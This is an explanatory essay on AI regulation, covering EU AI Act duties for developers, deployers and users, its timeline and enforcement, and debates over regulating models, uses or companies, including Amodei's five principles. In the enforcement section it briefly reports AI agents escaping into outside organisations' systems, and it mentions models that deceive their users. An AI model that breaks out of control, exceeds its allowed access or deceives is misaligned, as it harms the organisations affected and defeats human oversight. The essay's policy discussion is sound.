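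| | Developer | Software company | Retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal role** | Provider of a general-purpose model | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployer, meaning a professional user |
| **Main duties** | Document the model, publish a training-data summary, reduce systemic risks | Check for bias, document and certify the product, make human oversight possible | Follow the instructions, have a trained person oversee the system, keep its logs, tell applicants |
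| **Supervisor** | The Commission's AI Office | A national authority | A national authority |
| **Duties start** | August 2025 | December 2027 | December 2027 |

This looks like the American division between carmakers and drivers, but the companies depend on each other more. The software company can't fully check its ranking for discrimination without knowing something about the model underneath. The Act therefore requires the two companies to agree in writing on what information, access and help the developer will provide.

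The software company might also train the model further on old applications, but this usually won't make the company the provider of a new model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) suggest that it becomes one if the extra training uses more than a third of the original compute. Few customers could afford that much for a leading model.

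### When a user changes the purpose

Now suppose the retailer asks an ordinary chatbot to rank the applicants instead of buying the product. Under *Article 25*, as the European Commission publishes it, anyone who makes a general-purpose system high-risk by changing its purpose becomes its provider. The retailer would then have to do everything the law requires of the software company, including certifying the system.

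The chatbot's maker stops being the provider of that system, but it must help the retailer by handing over documentation, disclosing known failures and giving access for testing. The maker can avoid these duties by clearly specifying in advance that nobody may turn its chatbot into a high-risk system, but the retailer would then be responsible for a system it can't examine.

Holding the retailer responsible is fair, since it chose the purpose. But enforcement is hard because changing a chatbot's purpose takes one typed sentence that no inspector sees. Regulators are still more likely to catch the retailer than an anonymous hacker, because a business has an address, staff who might complain, and records of whom it rejected.

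For one kind of misuse, the EU no longer relies on intended purpose alone. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the ban, applies it both to systems built for this purpose and to other systems if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. A general image generator can therefore be banned even if its provider doesn't advertise it for making nude images.

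This approach suits images because a filter can often recognise a forbidden picture regardless of the user's motive, although it can't check consent. It would work less well for hiring, where the same ranking of applicants might be part of an unlawful decision or a classroom exercise.

### What applies in December 2026

The rules for high-risk uses came first in the 2021 draft, but they will apply last.

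| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on some practices, such as social scoring |
| August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | Fines for model providers; labelling rules for chatbots and deepfakes |
| December 2026 | The ban on sexual images described above |
| August 2027 | Duties for models released before August 2025 |
| December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses, including hiring |
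| August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as lifts |

The duties for high-risk AI systems were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline for doing so, only eight of the 27 member states had named their contact point for market surveillance to the Commission.

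In December 2026 the developer in the example therefore risks a fine of €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The software company and the retailer have no high-risk duties yet, although laws on discrimination and personal data still apply to them. Even after December 2027, a product already on sale stays exempt until its design changes significantly. Lawyers will probably argue over whether replacing the model inside it counts as a significant change.

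The reason for this order is partly practical. One office can supervise a few dozen model developers, but rules on uses need standards for each field and competent officials in every country. This work grows with the number of uses a technology has.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. OpenAI and Anthropic received requests about AI agents that had broken into outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). OpenAI was asked about the July escape into Hugging Face's systems, and Anthropic about a model that had got into three organisations.

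Some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover these incidents. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the law excludes models in research and development that are not yet on the market. If the lawyers are right, a developer would have to notify the Commission of a powerful model during training but might not be responsible under the Act for what the model did in a test.

### Regulating applications

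The French, German and Italian objection of 2023 still has supporters. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model's generality makes it a poor target for regulation. One model can write a children's story, draft a contract and check a program. The story might be unsuitable for children, the contract might contain invented law, and the program might have security holes. A rule covering all three uses can address only what they share, which is mostly technical properties like size and compute. Wang and colleagues call such rules "broad in scope, but shallow in substance" and want regulators to target uses and their effects.

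The argument for regulating uses rather than models is strongest where an institution already stands between the AI and the person it might harm. For example, a bank regulator knows what a fair loan decision is and can inspect the bank. The argument is weaker when someone uses a model at home to write malware, because the use is hard to see and the harm may come before any inspection.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) add that some dangers arise before anyone uses the model. If training produces a model that deceives people, its users may be the ones deceived and may be unable to detect the deception.

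Rules on uses can also apply very broadly. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required impact assessments for AI decisions affecting access to jobs. On their reading, a small firm might have needed one just to advertise a vacancy on social media, because an algorithm determines who sees the advertisement. Texas did not pass the bill, but the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses also includes software for targeting job advertisements.

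### Regulating models

A rule on models can take effect before thousands of companies adapt them to their own purposes. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* gives the case for using training compute to decide which models to cover. For a given type of model, compute correlates strongly with capability and is fairly easy to measure, and a high threshold exempts small developers. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that when developers improved models mainly by making them larger, regulators could roughly predict the next model's abilities from the resources put into it.

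SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that OpenAI's o1-mini would almost certainly have fallen below it, although this small reasoning model beat many leading models at mathematics and programming. They also ask whether a regulator should count the computation used when a developer has one model write training data for another, restarts a failed run, or lets a model keep learning after release. The answer in each case could determine whether a model crosses the threshold.

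Regulators could instead cover any model with a demonstrated dangerous ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers would then have a reason not to look for such abilities. This is a serious problem because the public depends on developers for most of what it knows about these abilities. The court that held Prodigy liable because it had screened messages similarly gave online services a reason not to screen.

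### Regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the developer as a whole. In their illustrative text, the rules apply to anyone who spends over $1 billion a year developing broadly capable AI. They compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, which rarely happens to a medicine already on the shelf. Company-wide rules can also cover stolen research secrets, sabotage by employees, and several small models working together, which rules about a single model might miss.

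This approach suits a general-purpose technology because legislators don't have to predict how people will use it. But it doesn't determine whether a retailer may use a chatbot to rank job applicants, and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some uses may need their own rules.

Regulating companies also relies on dangerous abilities staying expensive. DeepSeek estimated that V3's final training run cost about $5.6 million, excluding salaries and earlier experiments. That is about 1/180 of the proposed trigger. A smaller company could reproduce last year's leading abilities and publish the weights without coming under the rules. The approach is therefore better suited to governing the first appearance of a dangerous ability than its later spread.

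Legislators can combine these approaches. California's 2025 law SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but applies its strictest duties only to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. The US executive branch is considering a self-regulatory body whose rules would bind all frontier developers, according to an article in Lawfare.

### Amodei's five principles

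Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wants federal law to regulate both models and companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on how fast AI systems can build their successors, and government control over the pace of development. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

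None of the five principles covers hiring, lending or other ordinary uses. The speed limit is a rule about use, but it is unusually enforceable because the developer is the user, and an evaluator working on site could see whether it complied. Such evaluators would be chaperones in Kraakman's sense, and there are few enough leading developers for each to have some.

Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals got a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. One reason for caution is that an established company may favour rules that burden its competitors more than itself. This concern is somewhat justified for audits and evaluators, since Anthropic has already begun working with evaluators voluntarily and its rivals would have to catch up. It is weaker for the speed limit, which would burden the leading companies most.

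Rules are harder to enforce abroad. Koonin (2026) considers it broadly feasible to regulate applications within one country, but argues that governments can't verify frontier development worldwide as they could with earlier dual-use technologies. An American limit on the pace of AI development would not slow a Chinese developer. Amodei proposes seeking coordination with China while keeping export controls on chips, so his plan depends partly on controls that smuggling and better algorithms are weakening.

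Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and their leaders have joined calls for an AI bill, according to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026). President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto such a bill.
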